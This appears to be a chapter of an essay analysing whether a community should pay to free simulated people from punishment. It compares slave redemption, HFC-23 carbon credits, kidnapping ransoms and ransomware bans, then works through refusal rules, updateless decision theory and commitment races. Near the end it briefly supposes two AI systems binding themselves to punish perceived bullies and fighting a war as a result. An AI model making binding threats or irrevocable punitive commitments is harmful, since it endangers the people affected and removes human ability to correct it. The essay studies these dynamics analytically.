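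During Sudan's civil war of 1983 to 2005, raiders from the north carried off women and children from southern villages and kept or sold them as slaves. From 1995 Christian Solidarity International, a charity based in Switzerland, paid middlemen to bring people back, often for about $50 a person. By the early 2000s it claimed to have freed tens of thousands. In 2002 journalists from the Washington Post and elsewhere reported that middlemen and rebel officials had staged some of the rescues, passing off local villagers as slaves and keeping the money. The charity denied the allegations, and nobody knows how many of the rescues were genuine.

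The redeemers could see the people they were paying for, as the paying community would like to, but this helped less than one might expect. They could count heads but couldn't tell a slave from a villager, and the people who knew the difference had a reason to keep the count high. Passing villagers off as slaves wasted the donors' money, as fakers would waste the paying community's, but at least it didn't require anyone to capture a villager, and it left the number of slaves unchanged.

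Even when redemptions are genuine, buying slaves' freedom might cause more slave raids. The philosopher Martin Bunzl once feared that freeing one slave might lead to the enslavement of more than one new person, but he reports in *Fusion* that economists persuaded him otherwise. Summarising work by Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger, he writes that if he buys the freedom of 10 slaves, raiders will enslave no more than 10 new people and probably fewer.

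The redeemers can't cause more extra captures than the number of people they buy. Each person they buy is either someone an owner would otherwise have held or someone raiders would not otherwise have captured. An extra buyer can raise the price of slaves but can't lower it, and at a higher price ordinary owners buy the same number or fewer.

The number in each group depends on how strongly raiders respond to the price. Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best*, a page from an economics textbook, gives the most favourable case, in which the supply of slaves is fixed. Owners hold 1,000 slaves at a price of $15. Redeemers then bid the price up to $50. Owners want only 200 slaves at that price, so the redeemers buy and free the other 800. The table adds two cases. In the middle row, supply responds to the price as strongly as the owners' demand does, and in the last row raiders will supply any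 number at $15.

| Supply of slaves | Price | Redeemers free | Owners still hold | Extra captures | Cost per person fewer in slavery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $50 | 800 | 200 | 0 | $50 |
| As responsive as demand | $32.50 | 800 | 600 | 400 | $65 |
| Unlimited at $15 | $15 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | No reduction |

The redeemers could truthfully report 800 rescues in every row, but in the last row their only effect is 800 additional captures. That row also has the lowest price, so a charity that judged its success by rescues per dollar would rate it highest.

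Karlan and Krueger's limit applies only to the number of people in slavery, but raiders also burn houses and kill people who resist. In the middle row, 400 fewer people live as slaves, but 400 more go through a raid and temporary captivity. Most people would probably accept that exchange if captivity meant a few weeks with a trader and slavery meant a lifetime with an owner. They would be less sure if one in ten captives died on the way.

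The model also assumes that buyers and sellers find each other immediately. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* drops that assumption and reaches some different results. Large redemption programmes don't necessarily raise the price, so a steady price doesn't prove that they are harmless. A programme can also slow the flow of people into actual slavery while increasing the number whom raiders capture. Presumably raiders go out more often when there are more buyers, and redeemers buy some of the captives before slave owners can.

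Whether punishing communities would behave like slave owners depends on why they hold people. An owner who wants a field dug will take any healthy slave, which is why redemption fails when raiders can supply unlimited numbers. The believers want to punish particular criminals for particular crimes. If they sell a murderer's release, they can't replace him with a made-to-order victim who hasn't murdered anyone. Their supply of suitable people is close to fixed, as in the textbook's case, so a payment that persuades them to release someone leaves one fewer person in torment. The makers can replace whomever they release, since they design people to become guilty. Opportunists would find victims worth producing even if the payer were their only customer, so the last row is about right for them.

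However, a believer might accept a copy of the murderer as a replacement. If he thinks a copy inherits the original's guilt, he can keep making copies who deserve punishment, in his view, until his disk is full.

### Paying factories to destroy a gas

The chemical industry provides the closest real parallel to creating victims in order to sell their release. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases, a factory that burned its HFC-23 could earn one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide that would have caused the same warming. Companies and governments bought the credits to cover their own emissions.

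The price of the credits had little to do with the cost of destroying the gas. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for over €24 at their peak in 2008. At that peak, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 cost under €12,000 and earned about €288,000. Nineteen projects in developing countries received more than 540 million credits, around a third of all the credits issued under that part of the treaty. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that the credits for some waste gases could be worth more than it cost to make the main product. A factory in that position could profit from making the product just for the waste gas.

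*Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a study of these projects, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits than in periods when they could. This design is better than any in the kidnapping literature because it compares the same plant with and without a buyer. The periods weren't chosen at random, but the plants faced nothing like a civil war that could otherwise explain why their waste rose and fell with the rules on credits.

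Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, looked for the same thing in Russia, where plants earned credits under a separate scheme for industrialised countries. They studied three projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, in 2011 all three removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised their output of waste gas to record levels. The plants did not make correspondingly more of their main products, which rules out higher demand for those products as the reason for the increase.

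Something else may have changed at three projects in the same year, and three projects are a very small sample. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Anja Kollmuss as saying that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, and reports that a Russian expert on such projects rejected the charge. But the timing, the lack of a rise in output and the earlier findings from other countries all support the same explanation, and the potential profit was enormous. This is the only case here where it seems fair to say that payments to end a harm probably caused people to create more of it on purpose.

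A study from Resources for the Future, an American research institute, gives a more favourable account of the scheme in developing countries. It found that some plants had increased their refrigerant production in 2001–2004, the years that officials later used to decide how many credits each plant could earn. These plants received too many credits, but others received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. Even if the total was about right, individual plants could still have responded to the money. The study also shows that a cutoff date can reward sellers who were increasing the harm at the time, whether or not they expected the rule.

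Most bad credits were for emission cuts that would probably have happened anyway. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) assessed the whole scheme for industrialised countries and concluded that about three quarters of its credits probably did not represent extra reductions, because the factories and mines behind them would mostly have cut those emissions without being paid. Ord's counterfactual trust had failed on a huge scale, even though nobody had to create any new pollution. Of the six largest project types, which they examined closely, only the removal of nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants produced reliable credits overall.

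The scheme may have raised global emissions by an estimated 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The damage came from the buyers, who used worthless credits as permission to pollute more. A buy-out carries a similar risk only if a paying community starts to treat each release as permission to be cruel elsewhere. Otherwise, a community that pays an opportunist who would have stopped anyway loses only the money.

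### From gas to simulated minds

Sellers seem to respond most clearly to payments where the harm is easiest to produce and fully under their control. A Russian plant could make more HFC-23 by adjusting its own equipment. Kidnapping takes far more work, and it is still uncertain how much ransoms encourage it. Three cases can't establish a rule, and part of the difference may arise because the gas is easier to measure. But a simulated victim is much more like a tonne of HFC-23 than like a hostage, because it is easy to produce and the seller fully controls it.

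The checks were weak in all three cases, largely because the people receiving the payment were the ones who knew what would have happened without it. Factories wrote their own project documents, middlemen in Sudan vouched for the slaves they had brought, and JNIM is not going to reveal which hostages it would have taken without the prospect of a ransom. The gas inspectors had one advantage. A plant's waste is chemically tied to its output of refrigerant, so a rise in waste while output stays flat is suspicious. The nearest equivalent for punishment would be the number of offenders per thousand citizens, but a community that can copy offenders could keep that ratio from rising by copying citizens as well.

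If a factory makes HFC-23 and then burns all of it, the atmosphere is left roughly unchanged, but releasing a simulated person who was created for ransom doesn't undo what she has already suffered.

The other big difference is that simulated punishment could respond to payments much faster. Brandt and colleagues studied 36 years of kidnappings, and the change at the Russian plants showed up in annual figures. An opportunist with fast hardware could see an offer in the morning and have a million subjective years of punishment for sale by evening, so a buyer who waits until the end of the year to review the results may already be ruined.

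The paying community could run a randomized experiment, which nobody has done with ransoms. It could pick communities at random, offer 6 to half of them and nothing to the rest, and count the victims in both groups a month later. If the groups could trade with each other, communities in the unpaid half would move their victims to the paid half, making a small effect look large. The experiment also needs an accurate count of the victims, which is hard to get if communities hide copies.

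## Rules for refusing to pay

A paying community that can't count victims reliably may never learn whether its payments attracted more of them. It could instead decide in advance which demands to refuse. This is harder than it sounds because of a dilemma with three premises:

1. The community can save this victim now. For 6 units it can prevent a year of suffering that it would give up 10 to prevent.
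2. Paying endangers others later, because it encourages people to create or threaten more victims.
3. A rule against paying protects those later victims only if the community keeps it while a real victim is suffering.

If all three are true, the community has good reason to adopt the rule before any demand arrives, when it harms no one and may keep opportunists away. But once an opportunist is simulating a victim, the community also has good reason to break the rule. The rule has already failed to deter that opportunist, and keeping it means letting the victim suffer for the sake of people who may never exist. Opportunists who expect the community to give in at that point will ignore the rule from the start.

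The second premise is the easiest to dispute, since the ransom studies disagree about it and the believers were punishing people long before anyone paid. It is much more plausible when applied to opportunists, who can copy a file whenever doing so is profitable.

### Why opportunists may not believe the promise

In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, the economists Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) explain in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how likely an attempt to take a hostage is to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of taking a hostage and of winning concessions, and attack if they expect to gain. There are four possible outcomes: no attack, a failed attack, a hostage-taking that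 wins concessions, and a hostage-taking that wins none.

A government that promises never to concede to terrorists does so before it knows who the hostages will be. If the terrorists capture someone important enough, refusing will be worse for the government than conceding, and it will regret the promise. Economists call such a promise time inconsistent. Israel had a policy of not negotiating, but in 1974 it was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized in Maalot. According to War on the Rocks, Ronald Reagan declared in 1985 that America would never make concessions to terrorists. In 1985 and 1986 his administration traded arms for three hostages.

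According to Sandler and Arce, the promise is effective only if four things are true. The terrorists believe it, the government knows beforehand what refusing will cost, the terrorists gain nothing except through concessions, and the government spends enough on protection to stop kidnappings from succeeding. They consider all four doubtful in practice. (The fourth makes the promise rather redundant, since nobody needs to ransom a hostage whom the terrorists failed to catch.)

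An opportunist fits the third condition better than a terrorist does, because it wants money, not publicity or martyrdom. The fourth condition can't be met, because the paying community can't post guards in someone else's data centre. The opportunist can also choose victims who make refusal hardest, such as simulated children or a copied scan of someone the paying community loves.

Lapan and Sandler's model suggests binding the government in advance, for example with a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for conceding. The paying community could deposit 500 units with a third party and forfeit them if it ever pays. Buying 100 releases at 6 units each would gain it only 400, or 4 per release, so it would refuse to pay. But an opportunist could copy files until it had 126 victims. Paying would then gain the community 504, so the deposit would no longer deter it.

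A fine for each release would solve the copying problem, but the opportunist could respond by lowering the price. A fine of 5 stops the community from paying 6, because the release is worth only 4 more than its price. At a price of 4, the community gains 6 from the release, so it buys the release and pays the fine, and the opportunist still makes a profit of 3. The fine has to be at least 9 to rule out every price at which an opportunist could profit from creating a victim. A fine that high also rules out every purchase from the believers, who won't sell for less than 2.

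Reputation can also act as a deposit. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that someone who publicly swears never to give in loses credibility by giving in, which makes the oath easier to believe. This works best for a community that expects many more demands, because one that expects only this demand has much less reason to protect its credibility.

### Governments that refuse

The American policy of making no concessions to terrorists began almost by accident, as President Nixon's answer to a specific question at a press conference. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the policy to March 1973, when the group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, freedom for the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. Nixon said that the United States would not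 give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard the news and within hours murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian.

When guerrillas kidnapped American diplomats in Latin America before 1973, the US government's original aim was mainly to make the local government responsible for getting them back, not to deter kidnappings. It tacitly approved when several governments released prisoners in exchange. Emotion also played a part. Secretary of State William Rogers said in private that the country needed a "masculine policy", slamming his fist into his palm each time he said it.

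Jenkins finds little historical evidence that the policy reduces kidnappings, and suggests that kidnappers may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. One database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. The perpetrators are unknown in 118 of those cases, but most of them seem to have been criminals who wanted cash and didn't mind whether it came from a government or a family. The policy never stopped families and employers from paying. Kidnappers may also have doubted the policy because Reagan's officials sold arms to Iran to free hostages. The sales did bring individual hostages home, but the kidnappers' allies took others in the meantime, so the kidnappers always had some left to trade.

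The record of actual concessions is more informative than the speeches. Jenkins reports figures from Brandt and colleagues for how often kidnappers won concessions.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Other governments made some of the concessions for American hostages, but kidnappers benefit no matter who pays. Before 2001, a kidnapper who studied the outcomes of past kidnappings would have had no reason to avoid Americans, whatever their presidents said.

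Researchers disagree about whether kidnappers consider the results of past kidnappings at all. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is evidence that they are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but calls it largely anecdotal. A 2015 West Point study, summarised by Jenkins, found that nationality affects what happens to hostages but apparently not who becomes one, because kidnappers tend to take whoever is within reach. But Brandt and colleagues think there would have been more American hostages without the US policy of refusing to pay.

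Jenkins tentatively concludes that there is stronger evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing prevents it. Paying can encourage kidnapping even when one government's refusal does little to protect its own citizens, if kidnappers learn a hostage's nationality only after the capture. He thinks the most effective way to reduce kidnapping is to catch the kidnappers and destroy their gangs, but the paying community has no police who could do that in another community's territory.

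A 1991 Italian law tried to stop the people most likely to pay a ransom from doing so. It required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's close relatives. Kidnappings for ransom had peaked at more than 70 a year in the late 1970s and had fallen a long way before 1991. They became rare during the 1990s, and the law's supporters gave it some of the credit, but better policing may explain much of the decline, and some gangs probably found drugs more profitable. Critics said the law encouraged families to hide kidnappings from the police and borrow the ransom from friends, which would also make the official figures too low. Jenkins writes that outlawing ransoms in Italy and Colombia had "little apparent effect".

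### Bans on ransomware payments

Governments are now trying something similar against ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data until the owner pays. Britain began consulting on a ban in January 2025. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and providers of critical infrastructure from paying. Medium and large businesses would have to report attacks but could still pay. The ban is not yet law, and the government plans to include it in a National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban.

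RUSI's *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (2025) explains that the UK government's consultation also proposed requiring victims to get government authorisation before paying. By July 2025 the government was proposing only that businesses outside the ban notify it first, and Infosecurity Magazine found no mention of that requirement in the December announcement.

The Cabinet Office calls the ban the first of its kind. It may be the first to cover a whole country, but North Carolina and Florida banned ransom payments by their public bodies in 2022. StateScoop's *Time will tell if states' ransomware payment bans curb threat* was noncommittal about the results. A North Carolina official told Government Technology that ruling out negotiation helps everyone concentrate on restoring services. That would be a benefit even if the ban deterred nobody, and people who study hacking doubt it will reduce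 attacks, according to the same article.

One critic, a sales executive at a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that many British public bodies already had policies against paying. If so, the ban mainly makes their refusal more believable. A hospital can abandon its own policy under pressure, but it would have to break the law to ignore a ban. Lapan and Sandler's model requires a severe punishment for paying, so it matters a great deal that the government hasn't said what the punishment for breaking the ban is.

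For the ban to work, gangs also have to notice it and change their behaviour. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the plan assumes criminals will stop attacking indiscriminately and adapt to the new rules. If they don't, they may find other ways to make money from the systems they break into. Opportunists would be easier to inform, because they make their victims for a particular buyer and can be expected to read that buyer's rules first.

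### Paying no more than a captive is worth

Jewish law has limited ransoms since about the year 200, when the Mishnah, a legal code, forbade ransoming captives for more than their worth, for the sake of the good order of the world (Gittin 4:6). The limit needed justifying because Jewish tradition regards ransoming captives as one of the most important duties. The Talmud offers two explanations, that high ransoms might impoverish the community or that they might encourage kidnappers to take more captives.

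The two explanations lead to different rules for a rich man who wants to ransom his daughter with his own money. He may pay under the first, because he burdens nobody else, but not under the second, because his payment would encourage kidnappers just as much. The Talmud mentions that Levi bar Darga ransomed his daughter for 13,000 gold dinars, and that a rabbi asked whether the sages had approved. In 1286 the German king imprisoned Meir of Rothenburg, a leading rabbi. According to a later account, Meir forbade his followers to pay the enormous ransom, and he died in prison in 1293.

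A price cap would suit the paying community perfectly if sincere sellers accepted the capped price and opportunists didn't. Sincere sellers accept any price above the value they place on the punishment, and opportunists create victims whenever the price is above the cost of creating one. A price that attracts only sincere sellers must therefore be above that value and below that cost, which is possible only if the cost is higher than the value. In the base example, the cost is 1 and the value is 2, so no such price exists. If creating a victim cost 3, any price between 2 and 3 would work.

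If the community charged sellers a fee of 2 for each application to raise the opportunists' costs, the believers would have to pay it too. The opportunists' cost would rise to 3 and the believers' minimum price to 4, leaving the same gap between them. To change that gap, the extra cost has to fall only on people who make new victims, as a tax on creating minds would. Even such a tax wouldn't affect opportunists who only threaten to create victims.

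Capping the price is still better than paying whatever a seller asks. With a cap of 2.5, an opportunist makes 1.5 on each victim instead of 5. Competition for chips also ends the trade sooner, because the cost of a victim only has to rise to 2.5 instead of 6.

### Refusing most of the time

The community could also make creating victims unprofitable by paying only some of the time. Suppose it pays each demand with probability *r*. An opportunist spends *c* to create a victim. If the community pays, the opportunist receives the price *p*. If not, it carries out the threat, at a cost of *k*, to keep its future threats believable. Its expected profit is

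*rp* − (1 − *r*)*k* − *c*,

which is zero or less whenever

*r* ≤ (*c* + *k*) / (*p* + *k*).

In the example, *c* and *k* are both 1 and *p* is 6, so the community can safely pay up to two demands in seven. It has to pay believers at the same rate because it can't tell them from opportunists. Its expected gain from the believers' 100 offenders falls from 400 to about 114, and about 71 of the offenders stay where they are.

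A lower price allows better odds, so this rule works well with a price cap.

| Price | Highest safe chance of paying | Expected releases out of 100 | Paying community's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 57% | 57 | 429 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 350 |
| 6 | 29% | 29 | 114 |
| 9 | 20% | 20 | 20 |

At 2.5 the community gains slightly more than it would by paying 6 every time, though it frees 43 fewer people. It also has to persuade the believers to accept 2.5, a payment that leaves them almost none of the gains from the trade.

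For opportunists who only make threats, the limit at a price of 6 is still one demand in seven, and at those odds the community's expected gain drops to about 57.

The community could pay more often if threateners lost more by carrying out their threats. In a variation on Alice's threat to Bob in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is certain to press it in response, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. If the community could likewise impose a penalty of 9 on anyone who punishes a victim after a refusal, *k* would rise to 10 and *r* could be as high as 69 percent. But the believers would go on punishing after a refusal as well, because they always have. The community would have to penalise them too, and so would itself be making threats.

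A refusal in the lottery has to be final. If an opportunist can give a refused victim a new name and apply again, the opportunist's chance of being paid at least once rises from 29 to 49 percent, and creating victims becomes profitable again. The same happens if two communities run separate lotteries and the opportunist enters both. Making more copies doesn't help an opportunist whose odds are set correctly, because it expects no profit on any of them.

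A lottery would also be painful to run. In 71 cases out of 100, the community would have to refuse a fair offer and turn away a hundred real people because of a random number. It also couldn't say that it treats every victim alike, as a community that never pays can. Officials would be tempted to draw again for sympathetic cases. The American record since 2001, with concessions in about one case in nine, resembles this kind of lottery, though nobody designed it that way.

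### Paying only for punishments that predate the offer

A cut-off date, borrowed from pollution control, seems more humane. The paying community publishes a list of everyone who was being punished on some date before the announcement, and offers 6 for each of them. An opportunist who creates a victim after that date gets nothing for her. Communities that stretch sentences can sell the sentences they had already imposed, but not the years they add later. The list also has to record how many copies of each offender existed, because otherwise a seller could copy one listed offender a thousand times and claim payment for every copy.

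This avoids the dilemma as long as there is only one date. The existing victims go free, and later opportunists have nothing to gain. But the believers keep convicting people. If they convict five a year, then after twenty years they hold 100 new offenders, none of them on the list. As with the first 100, the paying community will notice that these people already exist and are suffering, and that a new date in the past would free them without rewarding anyone who creates a victim in the future.

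Opportunists can follow the same reasoning twenty years early. Suppose one of them expects a possible second date in five years. Creating a victim and punishing her until then costs it 5. If she qualifies, a ten-year contract at 6 a year brings in 60, so the plan is profitable if the chance of a second date is better than one in twelve. Once the community has set a second date, few opportunists will think the chance of a third is that low. Tax amnesties create the same difficulty, because each new one gives people a reason not to pay their taxes until the next.

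In the 1790s, Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews from the pirates of Algiers, and pirates from Tripoli then demanded their own payment, according to War on the Rocks. One writer observed that in dealings with these states, "no payment was ever final". Over the next twenty years, the pirates kidnapped another 700 Americans.

The community could make a second date less likely by giving all the money it plans to spend on releases to a trustee who holds the list and cannot add names. This resembles Italy's frozen assets, except that the community would freeze its own. It could still raise new money later, and some of its members would certainly want to.

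### When others keep paying

A rule is much weaker if only some buyers follow it. Argentina's government took a hard line when guerrillas began kidnapping people in the early 1970s, so the guerrillas turned to the executives of large companies. Jenkins describes how their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies sent their expatriates home, the kidnappers took local employees instead. A single kidnapping could bring in more than a million dollars, as much as guerrillas in neighbouring Uruguay got from robbing about thirty banks.

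In that case refusing may have protected officials by putting executives at greater risk. Sandler and Arce describe a similar problem among countries that spend money on guards and barriers, which may only send the terrorists elsewhere. Some governments go further and tacitly agree to let a terrorist group operate on their territory as long as it does them no harm. This is the best choice for each government alone, but it undoes the efforts of the others.

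The inequality for partial refusal also gives the number of paying communities needed to undermine a rule. Suppose ten communities agree never to pay, but some secretly do, and opportunists pick targets at random because they can't tell which ones pay. An opportunist that creates a victim first must be paid more than two times in seven to profit, so at least three of the communities must be payers. An opportunist that only makes threats must be paid more than one time in seven, so two payers are enough. If only one community pays, neither kind of opportunist profits, and the agreement survives.

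But it lasts only while the cheat stays hidden. If opportunists learn which community pays, they will send all their demands to it. The other nine will receive none, but they will hardly think the rule has worked, because they care about the victims whom opportunists now create to extort the tenth. An opportunist could also show the same victim to all ten communities. It would then need only one of them to pay, and wouldn't have to know which one would.

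The temptation to break the agreement and pay is strongest when the agreement is working. With nine communities refusing and few opportunists around, most sellers are sincere, so the tenth community can buy real releases cheaply and reason that one small exception won't bring the opportunists back. It may be right, but each of the other nine could make an exception for the same reason, and together those exceptions could bring the opportunists back.

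### The people a refusal leaves behind

The most obvious objection to all these rules is that they sacrifice existing victims to protect others who might never exist. The harm to existing victims is well documented. According to the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Western ones. Jenkins thinks the refusal to pay explains only part of the difference. The same groups killed 32 percent of their British hostages, whereas other kidnappers killed 6 percent of theirs. He also cites New America's finding that more French hostages died after the French government moved towards a no-concessions policy in 2010.

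Ransomware bans could leave people to die too. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* mentions an attack on Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals. The disruption delayed a test result, and a patient died. A hospital that could restore its systems by paying would struggle to explain to the next patient's family that it refused in order to discourage crime in general.

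Defenders of refusal can answer that later victims will suffer just as much, even though nobody can identify them yet. This is a good answer if there are enough of them. Ignoring the money, refusing to pay for a release is better if paying would cause more than one extra year of punishment for each year it prevents. The kidnapping studies put the number at about one or lower, if they find any effect at all. For opportunists with fast computers, it could be in the thousands. The argument for abandoning a victim therefore depends on an estimate, and the victim is the one who suffers if it is wrong.

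The reasoning for refusing is also uncomfortable, because a community that refuses lets one person suffer in order to influence what other people do. Retributivists object to punishing the innocent for deterrence on much the same grounds, and the believers might point this out. The paying community can reply that it isn't the one inflicting the pain, which is an important difference but of limited comfort to the victim.

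Jenkins thinks the American government should not pay ransoms, but he has taken part in cases where other people paid them and sees no contradiction. He thinks governments should catch kidnappers and destroy their organisations, which doesn't prevent private parties from saving lives. The paying community could divide the work in the same way, with a public treasury that never pays and private charities that sometimes do. This would rescue some of the people who would get no help under a strict rule. But an opportunist would take money from either source, so the charities would need the same price cap, odds or cut-off date that the treasury's strict rule was meant to avoid.

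## Commitments between parties that can predict each other

A refusal rule doesn't deter people who doubt it, and governments have given people plenty of reasons for doubt. But if software decides how a community responds to demands, the community can publish the code, and an opportunist can run a copy to see what it would do. The community could test the opportunist's software in the same way. Neither side could then bluff, but whether threats stopped would depend on who committed to what, and when.

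### What makes a threat work

In Baumann's button example, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not doing it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well, and Alice's threat meets all of them to some degree:

- The threatener has a lot to gain compared with what it could lose. Alice could gain $1,000 or lose $500.
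- The target has little to gain by refusing compared with what it could lose. If Bob refuses, he saves $1,000 if Alice backs down, but ends up $9,000 worse off than if he had paid if she doesn't.
- The threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. Pressing the button costs Bob 20 times as much as it costs Alice.

If Bob considers only this one encounter, he should pay whenever he thinks Alice is more than 10 percent likely to press the button.

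An opportunist who demands 6 units for not simulating a year of punishment easily meets the first and third conditions, because it could gain 6 or lose 1, and the community would lose 10 if the punishment went ahead. But it does badly on the second. If the community refuses, it saves 6 if the opportunist is bluffing and ends up only 4 worse off than if it had paid if the opportunist isn't. It should therefore pay only if it thinks the opportunist is more than 60 percent likely to follow through. If the demand were 2, the threshold would be 20 percent, so an opportunist who demands less can succeed with a much less convincing threat.

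Even if perfect prediction replaced these percentages with certainty, it would be unclear who wins. If Alice and Bob can read each other's source code, Alice might see that Bob will refuse, realise that she has nothing to gain, and leave him alone. Or she might have verifiably committed to pressing the button if he refuses, in which case Bob sees this and pays. Baumann finds both outcomes plausible and sees no obvious solution.

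Being the worse predictor may even help. If Bob can read Alice's code but she can't read his, she can commit herself and be sure that he knows it, while his own commitments can't influence her because she can't see them. By the same reasoning, a paying community that publishes its refusal rule might do better if it can't understand the opportunist's software.

### The argument for never giving in

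The case for refusing every threat is short:

1. The paying community will refuse, whatever the threat.
2. The opportunist foresees this.
3. Carrying out a refused threat would cost the opportunist 1 unit and bring in nothing.
4. The opportunist therefore makes no threat.

If this works, nobody tests the refusal rule, so the community avoids the rule's worst feature, which is having to leave a victim suffering to uphold it. But the argument assumes that the opportunist predicts accurately, responds to incentives, and hasn't already committed itself.

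Prediction has to be fairly good, though not perfect. An opportunist that carries out refused threats expects to profit if it thinks the chance of payment is above one in seven. A community that would certainly refuse can therefore still receive threats, and see them carried out, if the opportunist thinks it is only 80 percent likely to refuse. It is difficult to look certain to refuse because people who would give in also want to look as though they wouldn't. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a rational observer should therefore be persuaded only by strong signals. Published code is a strong signal if it controls the treasury. If a council of humans can overrule the code, the opportunist has to predict what the council will do, and a member may want to pay because they can't bear to watch the threat carried out.

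The second assumption fails for anyone who likes the harm. Suppose an opportunist hates the paying community and would give up 1 unit to upset it. Carrying out a threat then leaves the opportunist no worse off on balance, so even a small chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile. If the community refuses to pay the believers, the negotiation ends and they punish their prisoners, as they were going to do anyway.

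The third assumption causes the most trouble. Before finding out who it is dealing with, an opportunist could install a program that punishes a victim whenever a demand goes unpaid, and give up the power to stop it. By the time it discovers the refusal rule in the community's code, neither side can back down. The table shows the opportunist's result first and the community's second.

| | Community always refuses | Community pays credible threats |
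|---|---|---|
| Opportunist has bound itself to follow through | −1, −10 | 6, −6 |
| Opportunist makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The opportunist made its commitment in the hope of meeting a community that pays, and found out only afterwards that this one always refuses. A defender of the argument can reply that it would be foolish to bind oneself against such a community, but the victim in the top left corner suffers just as much whether or not the threat was foolish.

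### Deciding as if one had not heard the threat

Some decision theorists think a rational agent should refuse even a threat that it knows is real. An agent following an ordinary decision theory takes the action that is best given everything it has learned, so it may well pay when a committed opportunist demands 6 to prevent a harm of 10. An agent following *updateless decision theory* instead acts on the rule it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. If refusing all threats was the best rule beforehand, the agent refuses, however convincing this particular threat is. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that an updateless agent might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible.

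Updateless agents sometimes give in to threats, depending on what they expected at the start. Suppose the community expects to meet 100 opportunists. Some bound themselves blindly and will threaten it whatever it does. The others will threaten it only if they foresee payment. If it pays, all 100 make threats and it loses 6 to each, or 600 in total. If it refuses, it loses 10 for each of the blind ones and nothing to the rest. Refusing is therefore better if fewer than 60 are blind. If 70 are blind, the community would lose 700 by refusing, so the updateless choice is to pay. This leaves out any effect of its policy on how many opportunists bind themselves blindly. The community has to rely on the estimate of that number it made when it knew least about its opponents.

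Updateless reasoning might also discourage the opportunists. An agent that sets aside what it knows about its own position might consider itself as likely to be a target as a threatener. If it also thinks that other agents reason much as it does, and so are likely to threaten if it does, it has a reason never to threaten anyone. But this is a lot to expect of an opportunist who owns nothing that anyone could hold hostage, because it would have to reason as if it didn't know this.

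### The race to commit first

If early commitments beat later ones, both sides have a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past malice created the choice they face. It calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reputation at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

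Which agent counts as committing "first" depends mostly on what each knows about the other, rather than on when each acts. An agent gives way to commitments it learns about before making its own, so it can lose by learning too much about its opponent too early. Each side therefore wants to commit before it has thought or learned much.

Even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than Nash's formula would give, and the other uses another standard formula. Years later they meet, disagree about what is reasonable, and are locked into a war.

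A buy-out could fail in the same way even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose the paying community commits never to pay more than 5 for a year's release, and the believers commit never to accept less than 7. Both would gain from any price between 2 and 10, and both may think they are being generous, but they can't agree on a price, so the 100 offenders are not released.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might see this coming and want to wait, but the fear that the other side won't wait would push them to commit sooner than they should. He also responds to the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He thinks this is partly because people are bad at binding themselves, whereas software can be altered. For example, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make the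 threat binding.

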